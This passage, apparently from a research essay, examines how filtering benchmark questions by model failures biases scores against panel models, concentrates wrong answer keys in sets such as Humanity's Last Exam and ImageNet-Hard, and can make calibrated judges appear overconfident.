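A test builder now runs X once, stores its answers and keeps only the questions it got wrong. These are the 40 that X can't solve and about 10 that it guessed wrong.

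| Questions scored | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 candidates | 50% | 50% |
| The 50 kept questions, using X's stored answers | 0% | 50% |
| The 50 kept questions, after running X again | 10% | 50% |

X's rise from 0% to 10% is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme result to give a less extreme one when measured again. On its second run, X guesses right on about half of the 10 questions where it was unlucky, which gives it about 5 correct answers out of 50. The stored run made X look worse than it was, and X hasn't improved since.

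Running X more times won't close the remaining gap of 40 points. The questions X can't solve made up 40% of the candidates but make up 80% of the test, while the questions Y can't solve are no more common than before. The test measures X's particular weaknesses, so Y scores five times as high even though it is equally good.

The lasting gap depends on how much the models' weaknesses overlap. Suppose instead that X and Y know the same 40 questions, fail the same 40, and guess independently on the rest. Y would then also score 10% on the kept questions, and X would have no disadvantage once someone reran it. Real models probably fall between these two cases, since some questions are hard for every model and others only for some.

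Humanity's Last Exam shows the first effect. Every model on the panel had answered all the exact-answer questions wrong, yet the same models got some of them right when the organisers retested the models on the finished exam. Overall, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The organisers attribute these scores to randomness in the models' answers and to lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

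Those results give less evidence of a lasting disadvantage for models on the panel. DeepSeek-R1, which wasn't on the panel, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, about the same as o1, which was. But nobody has published the two models' scores on all the candidate questions, so it isn't clear whether they would also have scored about the same without the filter.

A test of legal knowledge provides a clearer case, although its filtering was meant to remove multiple-choice questions that a model could answer from the options alone, with the question hidden. The filtering continued until Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 20.4% this way. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items, according to *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026). GPT-5.6 is a stronger model, so this isn't a comparison of equals, but it does show that a filter built around one model's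 failures may not work on another.

### An early warning from AFLite

Researchers had evidence of these problems before today's chatbots existed. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied a filtering method called AFLite, which relies on a single "adversary" model. AFLite doesn't use the adversary's final answers. It works in these steps:

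1. The adversary converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on random subsets of these lists and has them predict the answers to other questions.
3. It removes the questions that more than a set share of the classifiers got right.
4. It repeats the process with the remaining questions until few are easy enough to remove.

Phang and colleagues changed the method slightly so that the classifiers were never trained on test questions. They used each of 18 language models in turn as the adversary on four data sets, then scored all 18 models on each filtered test.

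Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests for every model. On MNLI, where a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80–90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%. Guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%.

The ranking of the models also changed from one adversary to the next. Phang and colleagues offer two explanations, though their results don't show how much each contributed. Each adversary may have given some models an advantage over others. The filter also pushed all the scores close together, between about 35% and 45% on the hardest sets, so a few lucky answers could have moved a model several places.

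They found a more specific bias against models built from the same pretrained base as the adversary. These models usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The only ones that didn't fall were the weakest, which were already at or near the bottom. This is consistent with the example of X and Y, since two versions of one base model probably share many weaknesses.

The same bias appeared in tests that people wrote to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large was the target of two rounds of a test called ANLI and scored well below chance on both. But few such tests existed, so Phang and colleagues drew only tentative conclusions.

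They recommended scoring a wide range of models and not using the adversary's own score to judge how hard a test is, but they didn't conclude that builders should stop filtering. They also thought that filtering with a diverse group of adversaries might reduce the harm to any one of them. This wouldn't solve every problem, since all the adversaries tended to leave in questions whose answers human annotators disagreed about.

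### Why a panel member's own vote can't help it

Current benchmarks mostly use a panel of models, instead of a single adversary, to select questions. Li proves that including a model in the panel can never raise its score, provided that the same answers are used to select the questions and to calculate the score.

Suppose a benchmark is built by testing four models and keeping each question that fewer than two of them solve. Model A's result affects whether a question is kept only when exactly one of the other three models solved it. If A also solves it, the total reaches two and the question is removed. Of the questions where A's result matters, the test therefore keeps only those A failed.

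Replacing A on the panel with an outside model, B, shows how much being on the panel lowers A's score. The swap affects only questions where the fourth member's result decides whether the question is kept. Of these, it removes the ones that A failed and B solved, and adds the ones that A solved and B failed. If A solves 20 of 100 questions when it is on the panel, and the swap removes five questions and adds five, A then solves 25 of 100, because it failed all five that were removed and solved all five that were added.

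The general formula is

A's gain from leaving the panel = [e × s + l × (1 − s)] / n,

where n is the number of questions in the test when A is on the panel, e is the number that leave, l is the number that enter, and s is A's score on the new test. In the example, this gives (5 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.75)/100 = 0.05, or five percentage points. Since s is between 0 and 1, neither term can be negative. The result therefore holds for any panel, any threshold and any fixed pool of questions.

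The proof gives the direction of the penalty but not its size. Li measured it using archived results for individual questions, with 100 random panels for each panel size. For each panel member, Li compared its score when an outside model replaced it on the panel with its score when the same outside model replaced a different member.

| Benchmark | Models on the panel | Average penalty (percentage points) |
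|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 8 | 4.07 |
| BigCodeBench | 96 | 0.39 |
| MMLU, filtered by MMLU-Pro's rule | 8 | 6.48 |
| MMLU, filtered by MMLU-Pro's rule | 64 | 1.03 |

A single vote decides fewer questions in a large panel. Doubling the size of the panel roughly halved the penalty on BigCodeBench, but reduced it more slowly on MMLU. A penalty of four to six points could easily reverse the order of two closely matched models if only one of them had been on the panel.

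Humanity's Last Exam used a panel of only four to six models, so penalties on the stored answers could have been large. But its published scores come from new runs, which Li's proof doesn't cover.

### How much of the penalty lasts?

A model's new answers may resemble the answers it gave when the questions were filtered, and so may the answers of related models. Li tested the first possibility using BigCodeBench, which has two versions of each task. Complete describes the required program in detail, while Instruct gives a shorter instruction in ordinary language. Panels of eight models voted using their Complete answers. Panel members lost 4.05 points on those answers and 1.24 points on their Instruct answers, which weren't used in the filtering.

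About a third of the penalty therefore carried over to the other format. The share was between 31% and 34% for all panel sizes from 4 to 64, whichever format Li used for the voting.

In the example of X and Y, by contrast, 80% of the penalty would last. X would have scored 50% if the benchmark had kept the questions that Y failed. Filtering by X's own failures instead lowers its score by 50 points on its stored answers and by 40 points on new ones. The smaller share on BigCodeBench suggests that much of the penalty there came from luck or from difficulties with one format, but Li's data are not enough to separate these two causes. A penalty caused by trouble with the detailed descriptions would disappear when the format changed but not when somebody reran the same test, so the share that survives an ordinary rerun could be more than a third.

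Li also tested whether a panel lowers the scores of models that are related to its members but never voted. For each of seven model lines, such as Qwen or Mistral, Li built panels of eight models, four of them from that line. Li then replaced three of those four with similarly capable models from other lines, and compared how the line's non-voting models scored on the tests produced by the original and altered panels.

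These models scored 0.66 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.80) on the tests from panels dominated by their own line, relative to similarly capable models from unaffected lines. Li detected the disadvantage in six of the seven lines, all except Mistral, and classed it as small because it was below one point.

This effect is much smaller than the drop of several places that Phang and colleagues found, but the two studies tested different situations. Phang and colleagues filtered questions with a single model and then tested closely related models. In Li's experiment, models from the line made up only half the panel, and the scored answers were in a different format from those used as votes.

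A larger panel doesn't necessarily protect related models. When Li removed both a member and its related models from the panel, the member's score rose by up to a further 0.25 points on BigCodeBench and 1.26 points on MMLU. This extra gain didn't shrink steadily as panels grew, unlike the penalty for a model's own vote. Twenty models from one company could therefore make a worse panel than eight from different companies.

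Li calls these studies exploratory. They cover only two benchmarks, with one archived run per model and prompt format, and Li used the models' names to infer which ones were related. Li also drew the panels at random, whereas benchmark builders choose theirs, often from models that are popular or cheap to run.

### Did filtering change MMLU-Pro's ranking?

MMLU-Pro provides a test of a filter that benchmark builders actually used. Li matched the text of the questions and found that 6,580 of MMLU's 14,042 original questions were still in MMLU-Pro. Archived MMLU results existed for five of the eight panel models, but they came from different runs than the ones used to filter the questions.

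The kept questions were harder for almost every system, but the five panel models lost an average of 1.68 points more than systems of similar overall accuracy. The extra loss was 5.36 points for Llama-2-13B, 2.02 for Llama-2-7B, and about one point each for Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, while Yi-6B did about one point better than expected. To check whether this could be chance, Li calculated the same average for 53,130 groups of five systems that hadn't been on the panel. None had an average extra loss as large.

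The evidence is weaker for MMLU-Pro's own version of the questions, which has up to ten options per question. The six panel models with results on that version had a similar extra loss of 1.57 points, but about 14% of the comparison groups had a loss at least that large.

Li then counted how many pairs of systems ranked in a different order on the kept MMLU questions than on the full set. The table compares these counts with the usual range for random sets of the same size. "Unrelated" systems are those that don't descend from a panel model.

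| Systems compared | Pairs | Pairs that changed order | Usual range for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel models and unrelated systems | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 |
| The same, but only systems scoring at least 30% on the kept questions | 595 | 7 | 1–8 |
| Descendants of Llama-2-7B against unrelated systems | 770 | 315 | 1–9 |

Most of the changes in the first row involved systems that scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. The 31 unrelated systems that scored below 40% on the full set all scored between 24.2% and 27.3% on the kept questions, so their ranks there were mostly luck. In the second row, which leaves out the systems scoring below 30%, the order changed about as often as it would on random sets.

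The third row is harder to explain by luck. Llama 2 models had four of the eight votes, and about 41% of the pairs containing a Llama-2-7B descendant and an unrelated system changed order. Any harder set of questions would reorder some weak models, so Li also drew random sets that matched the kept questions in subject, estimated difficulty and the position of the correct answer. On those sets, only 34 to 44 of the 770 pairs changed order.

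When Li added 79 descendants of panel models to the comparison, 36 pairs had reversals that were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In every pair, the system that lost its lead descended from Llama-2-7B or Llama-2-13B. A developer who fine-tuned Llama 2 could therefore have beaten a rival on the full MMLU but scored lower on the kept questions.

These results don't prove that the panel caused the reordering. Experts removed faulty questions after the models had voted, and MMLU-Pro's published files don't show which questions were removed at which stage. Li's matched sets were also slightly easier than the kept questions. Li chose the 30% cut-off after seeing the results, so the small change in the second row should be read with some caution.

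### The case for filtering

The evidence against filtering is narrower than the example of X and Y might suggest. Among systems clearly above chance, Li found little sign that MMLU-Pro's filter had disturbed the ranking. The same was true of BigCodeBench-Hard, where 935 of 11,628 pairs of models changed order between the full benchmark and the hard tasks, but none of these reversals was statistically clear. Picking 148 tasks at random would usually have reordered 615 to 975 pairs, so the loss of reliability came mainly from having fewer tasks.

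Filtered tests can also separate models that score about the same on older tests. GPT-4o led GPT-4-Turbo by 1 percentage point on MMLU and by 9 points on MMLU-Pro. Neither model was on the panel or descended from Llama 2, so neither had an obvious advantage. The filter isn't the only reason for the wider gap, since MMLU-Pro also has new questions and more answer options.

Wider gaps between scores are useful only if they reflect more evidence. Li cites an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, another coding test, in which no two neighbouring entries among the top 30 differed significantly. Rescoring them on only the tasks that some but not all of the top 20 had solved spread out their scores and swapped the order of three neighbouring pairs, but the differences between neighbours were still not significant.

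A filtered test can still track progress, because its questions stay the same while the models improve. GPT-5 scored 25.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, and Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% on the text-only questions. Comparing these scores with GPT-4o's 2.7% may exaggerate the improvement, because the questions were chosen partly by whether GPT-4o failed them.

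DeepSeek-R1 is a fairer starting point because, like GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, it wasn't on the panel, and its 8.5% was also on text-only questions. The rise from 8.5% to 55.5% is far larger than any panel effect Li measured. Some of the rise could still come from models having seen the questions, which have been public since 2025, but the score is free of the advantage that Y has over X.

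## Why do hard question sets contain more wrong answer keys?

Adversarial filtering keeps questions that models fail, whether because the question is hard or because its answer key is wrong. Most questions with correct keys are removed because the filter models answer them correctly, but questions with wrong keys tend to stay because a correct answer to them is marked wrong.

### What filtering does to the share of wrong keys

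Suppose a test builder collects 1,000 candidate questions, of which 30 (3%) have a wrong key. The filter models solve 90% of the sound questions and never match a wrong key. The filter then keeps all 30 questions with wrong keys but only 97 of the 970 sound ones, so wrong keys make up 30/127, or about 24%, of the finished test. Bayes' rule gives the general result:

share of wrong keys after filtering = w × c / f,

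where w is the share of wrong keys among the candidates, c is the share of wrongly keyed questions that the filter keeps, and f is the share of all candidates that it keeps. In the example, this is 0.03 × 1 / 0.127.

Removing the questions that models answer correctly according to the key makes wrong keys more common whenever the models match a larger share of the right keys than of the wrong ones. If 3% of the keys were wrong and the models solved 90% of the sound questions, the share of wrong keys would rise to 13% even if the models matched half of them by making the same mistakes as the question writers. Using stronger models as the filter makes the problem worse. If they solved 99% of the sound questions and matched none of the wrong keys, about three-quarters of the remaining questions would have wrong keys.

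Wrong keys also limit how high a model can score. A model that answered all 127 questions correctly would get credit for only 97 of them, or 76%. As models approach that limit, wrong keys account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

| Sound questions solved | Score on the filtered test | Share of apparent errors due to wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 24% |
| 50% | 38% | 38% |
| 90% | 69% | 76% |
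| 100% | 76% | 100% |

### Evidence from photographs

The most direct measurement comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to test image classifiers. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation photos twice, so researchers can filter the photos and count the wrong labels that remain. Guo (2026) did this with 103 classifiers in *Hard or Mislabeled?*.

According to the more recent relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share rises to 28% among the photos that one standard classifier got wrong, and to 61% among the 1,892 photos that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong. By the formula above, this strictest filter kept about a fifth of the wrongly labelled photos but less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. A test builder would want correctly labelled photos of a single labelled object that no classifier recognised, but only 11% of the photos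 kept were of this kind.

Published benchmarks show this effect to different degrees. Guo found that 32% of the ImageNet photos in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built from classifier failures, had no correct label among the accepted answers. In ImageNet-A, another such benchmark, one annotator who couldn't see the models' answers found 10% of labels wrong, about the same as in ImageNet. After the filtering, people had selected clear, single-object photos for ImageNet-A, which may have removed many of the wrong labels. Its filter also let classifiers choose among only 200 categories instead of 1,000, which weakened the effect when Guo reproduced it.

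### How many keys are wrong in Humanity's Last Exam?

The process used to create Humanity's Last Exam could let in wrong answer keys. Contributors could get a question past the filter models and compete for a prize because its key was wrong, and reviewers didn't have to fully verify a question's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers, give or take 4 percentage points. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the check combined human review with AI analysis. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of terrestrial matter, and the listed answer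 was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only a few atoms of it have ever existed, that it is probably a solid, and that published tallies of terrestrial gases leave it out.

Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and reported that experts disagreed on about 18% of them. The figure rose to 25% when they counted any question on which even one expert dissented. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore reflect how much disagreement it takes to flag a question.

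In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Experts accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The 73% that were revised or left uncertain can't all be counted as having wrong keys, because some revisions corrected only the worked solution, which doesn't affect grading, and "uncertain" means that the experts couldn't establish whether the question was valid.

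The share of questions whose wording or answer changed is a more useful figure. Zhai and colleagues report models' gains on those questions and on the full text-only exam. The gains on the full exam are typically about 26% as large as those on the changed questions, which implies that the changed questions make up about 26% of the text-only exam.

| Review | Subjects | What counted as a fault | Share |
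|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree | 18% |
| Phan and colleagues, stricter count | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert dissents | 25% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All subjects | Question or answer needed revision | About 26% |

Even the last figure includes ambiguous questions and garbled notation as well as wrong keys. It could still be too low, because some of the uncertain questions probably have wrong keys.

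The revisions raised models' scores on the full text-only exam by about 8 to 12 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, went from 33% to 43% on that exam and from 14% to 52% on the revised questions alone. All seven models with reported results scored higher on the revised questions than on the corrected exam as a whole. Filtering could explain this, since a fairly easy question can enter a hard exam if its answer key is wrong. But other explanations are possible, because the revisers also consulted model answers and worked only in subjects where experts could reliably settle what was correct.

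### Regrading physics

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine six benchmarks whose questions have definite final answers. The reviewers assigned each case to one of three causes:

- A benchmark error is a wrong reference answer or a question that is ambiguous or lacks necessary information.
- A grader error is a correct answer that the scoring program rejected.
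- A model error is a wrong answer to a sound question.

For four of the benchmarks, reviewers saw only questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run. Ansari and colleagues dropped the faulty questions and scored the models on the rest. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, two sets of research-level questions, experts reviewed questions regardless of whether the model had answered them correctly, and repaired most of the faulty ones.

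Of 308 audited errors, 194 (63%) were benchmark errors, 95 (31%) were grader errors and 19 (6%) were model errors. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 86 of the 98 audited errors were benchmark errors. The table gives GPT-5.6-Sol's scores before and after correction.

| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Faulty questions | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 98 of 202, all failed | 86 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
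| PHYBench | 56 of 100, all failed | 13 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 of 100, all failed | 26 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 22 of 100, all failed | 18 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | 30 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

These increases have different causes. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, most of the audited failures were grader errors. For example, PHYBench's scoring program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key wrote the same quantity as √6P/18. On CritPt, the official answers weren't available, so the reviewers worked out their own. The model scored 82.6% against those answers on the 56 reviewed questions before anyone repaired the questions, so most of the rise came from the change in grading.

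On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, removing questions is enough to explain the whole increase. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions equals about 95.5 correct answers. The same number correct out of the 116 remaining questions would be 82%, slightly more than the corrected score. The removals can be justified, since a model shouldn't lose marks on a faulty question, but the corrected score depends heavily on the judgement of reviewers who saw the model's answer and an AI-generated preliminary review. Across the four benchmarks reviewed this way, two reviewers checked 196 questions and chose different causes for 56 of them, which went to a third reviewer.

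CMT-Benchmark gives the clearest evidence that faulty questions lowered scores. Its experts reviewed every question, sketching their own approach before reading the reference solution, and repaired 29 of the 30 faulty questions. GPT-5.6-Sol then scored 26 percentage points higher under the same grading procedure.

Hard tests also contain faults for reasons other than filtering. At least 18% of the sampled questions in UGPhysics, which come from undergraduate exercises, were faulty too. Research-level questions are harder to write and check, so filtering can't explain all of the much higher share of faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

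### Finding suspect keys from models' answers

Checking thousands of questions by hand takes a long time. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use the pattern of answers across many models to identify which questions to check first. Stronger models match the key more often than weaker ones when a question is sound, but may match it less often when the key is wrong.

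One study estimated the ability of 114 models and fitted two curves to their answers on each question. Under the first curve, an extremely strong model would always match the answer key, and under the second it never would. The better the second curve fits relative to the first, the more suspicious the question. In one suspicious case, the answer marked as better claimed that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

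Across seven benchmarks with 20,986 questions, a method for finding wrong answer keys flagged 874 questions. About 81% of these had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. Of the 200 most suspicious keys, 95% were wrong, not counting questions with no single best answer.

But another model, GPT-5.4, made those judgements after reading other models' arguments, so the 95% could be too high if strong models share a mistaken belief. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out shared mistakes. The much simpler method of ranking questions by how often the ten strongest models missed them reached 91.5% on the same measure, so most of the information comes from strong models disagreeing with the key.

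The method is least useful on the questions that strict filtering keeps. If every model fails a question, strong and weak models show no difference to analyse, so Land and Bikel had to inspect 27 such questions by hand. The method also needs many models, as precision among the top 100 questions fell from 98% with 114 models to 71% with seven. A difficult question with a tempting wrong option can look the same as a question with a bad key, because weak models guess while strong ones agree on the wrong option. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged questions as a list for review, not as corrections.

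### Why rechecking only failures is unfair

If auditors recheck only the questions that a model failed, corrections can raise that model's score but never lower it. Answers that matched a wrong key stay marked correct because nobody rechecks them.

Suppose two equally good models take a test of 100 questions, 20 of which have wrong answer keys. Each model gets 56 of the 80 questions with correct keys right. Of the other 20, it answers 14 correctly but gets no credit for them, gives the same wrong answer as the key on 3, and gives a different wrong answer on the last 3. Each model scores 59, although it answered 70 questions correctly.

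An auditor now rechecks A's failures and corrects every wrong key among them. This fixes 17 keys but leaves the three wrong keys that A matched, so A's score rises to 73. If B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, B's score rises to only about 68, and the audit has created a gap of about five points between equally good models.

Guo measured how large this kind of bias can be on ImageNet-Hard. When Guo added correct labels but still accepted the old ones, the best model's accuracy rose by 8.0 percentage points. When Guo accepted only correct labels, accuracy rose by 1.0 point on the photos that had a correct label, which could be due to chance. The model gained credit on 26% of its original errors but lost it on 13% of its original successes.

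The bias is probably smaller for questions with exact written answers, because a model is unlikely to match a wrong key by chance. It could be large if a model has learned the published keys. Land and Bikel found that one model, trained to rate other models' answers, matched 78% of the suspect keys on one type of test, compared with 38% for similar models. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong would not remove the credit that model received for matching those keys.

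The physics audit had the same weakness on the four benchmarks where it checked only the questions GPT-5.6-Sol got wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, that model led Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 percentage points before the audit and by 3.0 afterwards. Selective auditing could have widened the lead, but so could chance, since three points on 116 questions is three or four questions.

### What a fair audit sample looks like

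A fair audit draws questions at random from the whole test, including those that models answered correctly. Reviewers should work out their own answers before seeing the key, and shouldn't know any model's answers. Any correction or removal should then apply to every model.

The audit can cover just a sample of the questions. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes the general approach for data labelled by AI, which is to use the AI labels on the full data set, measure their bias on a hand-checked sample, and subtract it. Suppose a model scores 40% on 2,500 questions and experts check a random 200. Their corrections give the model credit on 21 questions and take it away on 4, a net gain of 17, or 8.5 percentage points. The estimated corrected score is 48.5%, give or take about 5 points.

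Auditors can still check failures more often, as long as every question has a known chance of selection. They could check half the failures and a tenth of the successes, then count each checked failure twice and each checked success ten times. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) shows that auditors can reach a precise result with fewer expert checks by prioritizing the labels that matter most, without losing the statistical guarantees.

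Those guarantees assume that the experts are right. Guo tested this by including photos whose correct labels were already known, and the annotator missed 4 of the 14 that were mislabelled. Two AI judges did much worse on ImageNet-A, where they jointly caught only one of the 14 wrong labels that the annotator found. Audit organisers can include some questions with known faults to estimate how many other faults the reviewers missed.

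## Can picking hard questions make people and models look overconfident?

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, states 80% confidence in each answer and gets 800 right. It is perfectly calibrated. A test builder then keeps only the 200 questions the model missed. On those questions its confidence is still 80% but its accuracy is 0%, so it looks overconfident.

As with the filtered accuracy scores described earlier, a second run would remove only the part of the apparent overconfidence that came from bad luck. If the model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly on every try, it will look calibrated again, but if it always fails the same 200 questions, its accuracy on them will stay at 0%.

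A filter built from other models' failures has a weaker effect. Let k be how many times likelier the filter is to keep a question that our model gets wrong than one it gets right. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of being right after filtering = odds before filtering / k.

When a calibrated model is 80% confident, its odds of being right are 4 to 1. If k is 10, the odds fall to 0.4 to 1, an accuracy of 29%. If the other models' failures are unrelated to this model's, k is 1 and its accuracy stays at 80%.

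Psychologists spent much of the 1990s arguing about whether something like this had happened to people.

### Trick questions in the almanac

Much of the evidence that people are overconfident comes from two-option general-knowledge questions, such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants. Participants pick an answer and state their confidence in it, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Overconfidence is their average confidence minus the percentage they got right.

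In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported what psychologists now call the hard-easy effect. People were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. Many psychologists have attributed overconfidence to faulty thinking, such as searching memory only for evidence that supports the answer already chosen.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attributed most of the apparent overconfidence to the choice of questions. They proposed that people who don't know an answer rely on a cue. One such cue for the size of a West German city was whether it had a football team in the top league. Among cities with more than 100,000 people, when only one city in a pair had a team, that city was the larger one 91% of the time. Someone who has learned this from experience will pick the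 city with the team and be justified in feeling about 91% confident.

But question writers prefer surprising pairs to random ones. For example, Rome is farther north than New York, but almost everyone gets this wrong. In 100 random pairs to which the football cue applies, the cue gives the wrong answer on nine. If a question writer keeps those nine and adds nine on which it is right, people who follow the cue will be 91% confident but 50% correct, even though their confidence is accurate for West German cities in general.

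Gigerenzer and colleagues knew of no earlier study of confidence that had drawn its questions at random from a defined set of things to ask about. Koriat (2018) sums up this line of criticism by saying that the researchers' camera is out of focus.

### Cities drawn at random

To test the idea, Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 of West Germany's 65 largest cities at random and asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The same students answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. A second experiment repeated the comparison with 97 new students and 21 newly drawn cities.

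| Questions | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, general knowledge | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 |
| Experiment 1, random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |
| Experiment 2, general knowledge | 71.6% | 56.2% | 15.4 |
| Experiment 2, random city pairs | 78.1% | 75.3% | 2.8 |

Overconfidence nearly vanished on average for the random pairs, but not at every confidence level. In the first experiment, students who said they were 100% sure of an answer about cities were right 90.8% of the time, compared with 72.4% for general knowledge. Their underconfidence when they thought they were guessing offset this overconfidence in the average.

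The students also estimated how many questions in each block of 50 they had answered correctly. Their estimates for the general knowledge questions were about one answer too low on average, even though their confidence in single answers had been far too high. Their estimates for the random city pairs were about nine answers too low. Gigerenzer and colleagues compare this to a wine taster whose friend sometimes brings out an odd bottle. The taster can be confident about each glass and still expect to get fewer right over the evening than that confidence implies. The students seem to have known that quizzes contain tricky questions, but not to have considered this when judging single answers.

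In 1994, Peter Juslin in Sweden similarly blamed apparent overconfidence on the informal way experimenters chose almanac questions. A later review, *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000), reports that these first studies with random sampling all found a bias close to zero, with 70–80% of answers correct.

### Was it selection or just difficulty?

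Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that the random city questions were also much easier than the general-knowledge ones. Psychologists already knew that people are less overconfident on easy questions, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. This effect could explain the whole difference in the table above, even if none of the questions were misleading.

Gigerenzer and colleagues had picked 50 city questions that were exactly as difficult as the 50 general-knowledge ones, and found the same overconfidence on both. This shows that people aren't unusually modest about cities. But it can't separate selection from difficulty, because they chose the city questions by how often the students had got them wrong. Choosing questions that way would make a perfectly calibrated group look overconfident, as it did the model at the start of this section.

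A better test is to sample questions at random from a subject that people find hard. Griffin and Tversky drew pairs of US states at random and asked people which state was higher on some measure. On population, people were 75% confident and 68% correct. They were even more overconfident on voting rates and education levels, where only about half their answers were right.

Brenner, Tversky and colleagues (1996) treated this as a refutation in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*. They also pointed to about 25 data sets that Juslin and two colleagues had collected using random sampling. Confidence was accurate on average across all of them. But people were overconfident in all five data sets where they got no more than 65% right, by an average of 7 points, and underconfident in all four where they got more than 78% right, by an average of 5 points. They concluded that difficulty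 matters more than how researchers pick the questions. They knew of no evidence that random sampling reduces overconfidence except through its effect on difficulty.

They also doubted that anyone can say which population a "representative" question should come from. The set of German cities with more than 100,000 people is clear enough, but it's hard to say what the equivalent would be for general knowledge. They thought it more promising to study predictions of things like the weather or sports results, where nobody can pick questions for their surprising answers. They cited overconfidence among doctors predicting pneumonia and economists predicting recessions.

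In their own experiment, Brenner and colleagues gave 39 Stanford students short personality profiles of other students and asked them to predict those students' answers to 78 questions about habits, preferences and careers. Average confidence was 72.1% and accuracy 59.6%. The researchers chose the questions to cover a wide range of activities, without trying to trick anyone, though they didn't sample them at random. Half the participants estimated what percentage of a group had given each answer, and they were just as overconfident as those who predicted one person's answers. So thinking in frequencies doesn't always reduce overconfidence, even if the Konstanz results might have suggested that it does.

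### What random error does

Some of the hard-easy effect would appear even if people had no bias. Juslin and colleagues describe several statistical causes and tried to correct two of them, which are easy to see in small examples.

Hard questions can make people look overconfident partly because people make random slips in using the confidence scale. Suppose somebody's true confidence is always 75%, and they are right 75% of the time, but they write down 65% or 85% at random. Their 85% answers look overconfident and their 65% answers look underconfident, but their average confidence is still correct. Brenner and colleagues point out that average confidence minus overall accuracy is a valid measure of bias however anyone plots the data. Slips do shift the average at the ends of the scale, however. Somebody who is purely guessing should write 50%, the lowest value on the scale, so they can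 only slip upwards, while somebody who is certain can only slip downwards. Random slips therefore produce overconfidence on very hard questions and underconfidence on very easy ones. Using the size of slips estimated from their own laboratory's data, Juslin and colleagues calculated that this effect alone would produce about 6 points of overconfidence when half the answers are right, and 6 points of underconfidence when all of them are.

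The other cause is that the same accuracy figure is used to measure both difficulty and overconfidence. Suppose people are 75% confident about a subject and would get 75% right if they answered every possible question on it. One researcher happens to draw a hard sample, on which people get 70% right, and another draws an easy one, on which people get 80% right. The first finds 5 points of overconfidence on hard questions and the second finds 5 points of underconfidence on easy ones, but both results are due to chance in which questions were drawn. The remedy is to split the questions in two, using one half to measure difficulty and the other to measure overconfidence.

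Juslin and colleagues applied both corrections to 17 random samples from their own laboratory. Before the corrections, overconfidence was about 19 points higher on a set where people got 60% right than on one where they got 90% right. The corrections reduced that difference to about 6 points. The remaining difference wasn't statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval ran from slightly below zero to about 14 points, so a fairly large real effect is still possible. They also warn that applying one correction on top of another can compound mistakes.

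In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) later worked out mathematically when the effect must appear, and concluded that judges of every type will nearly always show it. If so, finding it in another data set is weak evidence for any particular theory of how people think.

### What the review found

Juslin and colleagues also gathered the available results on two-option general-knowledge questions, 130 independent samples in all.

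| How researchers chose the questions | Samples | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a defined set | 35 | 73% | 72% | 1 |
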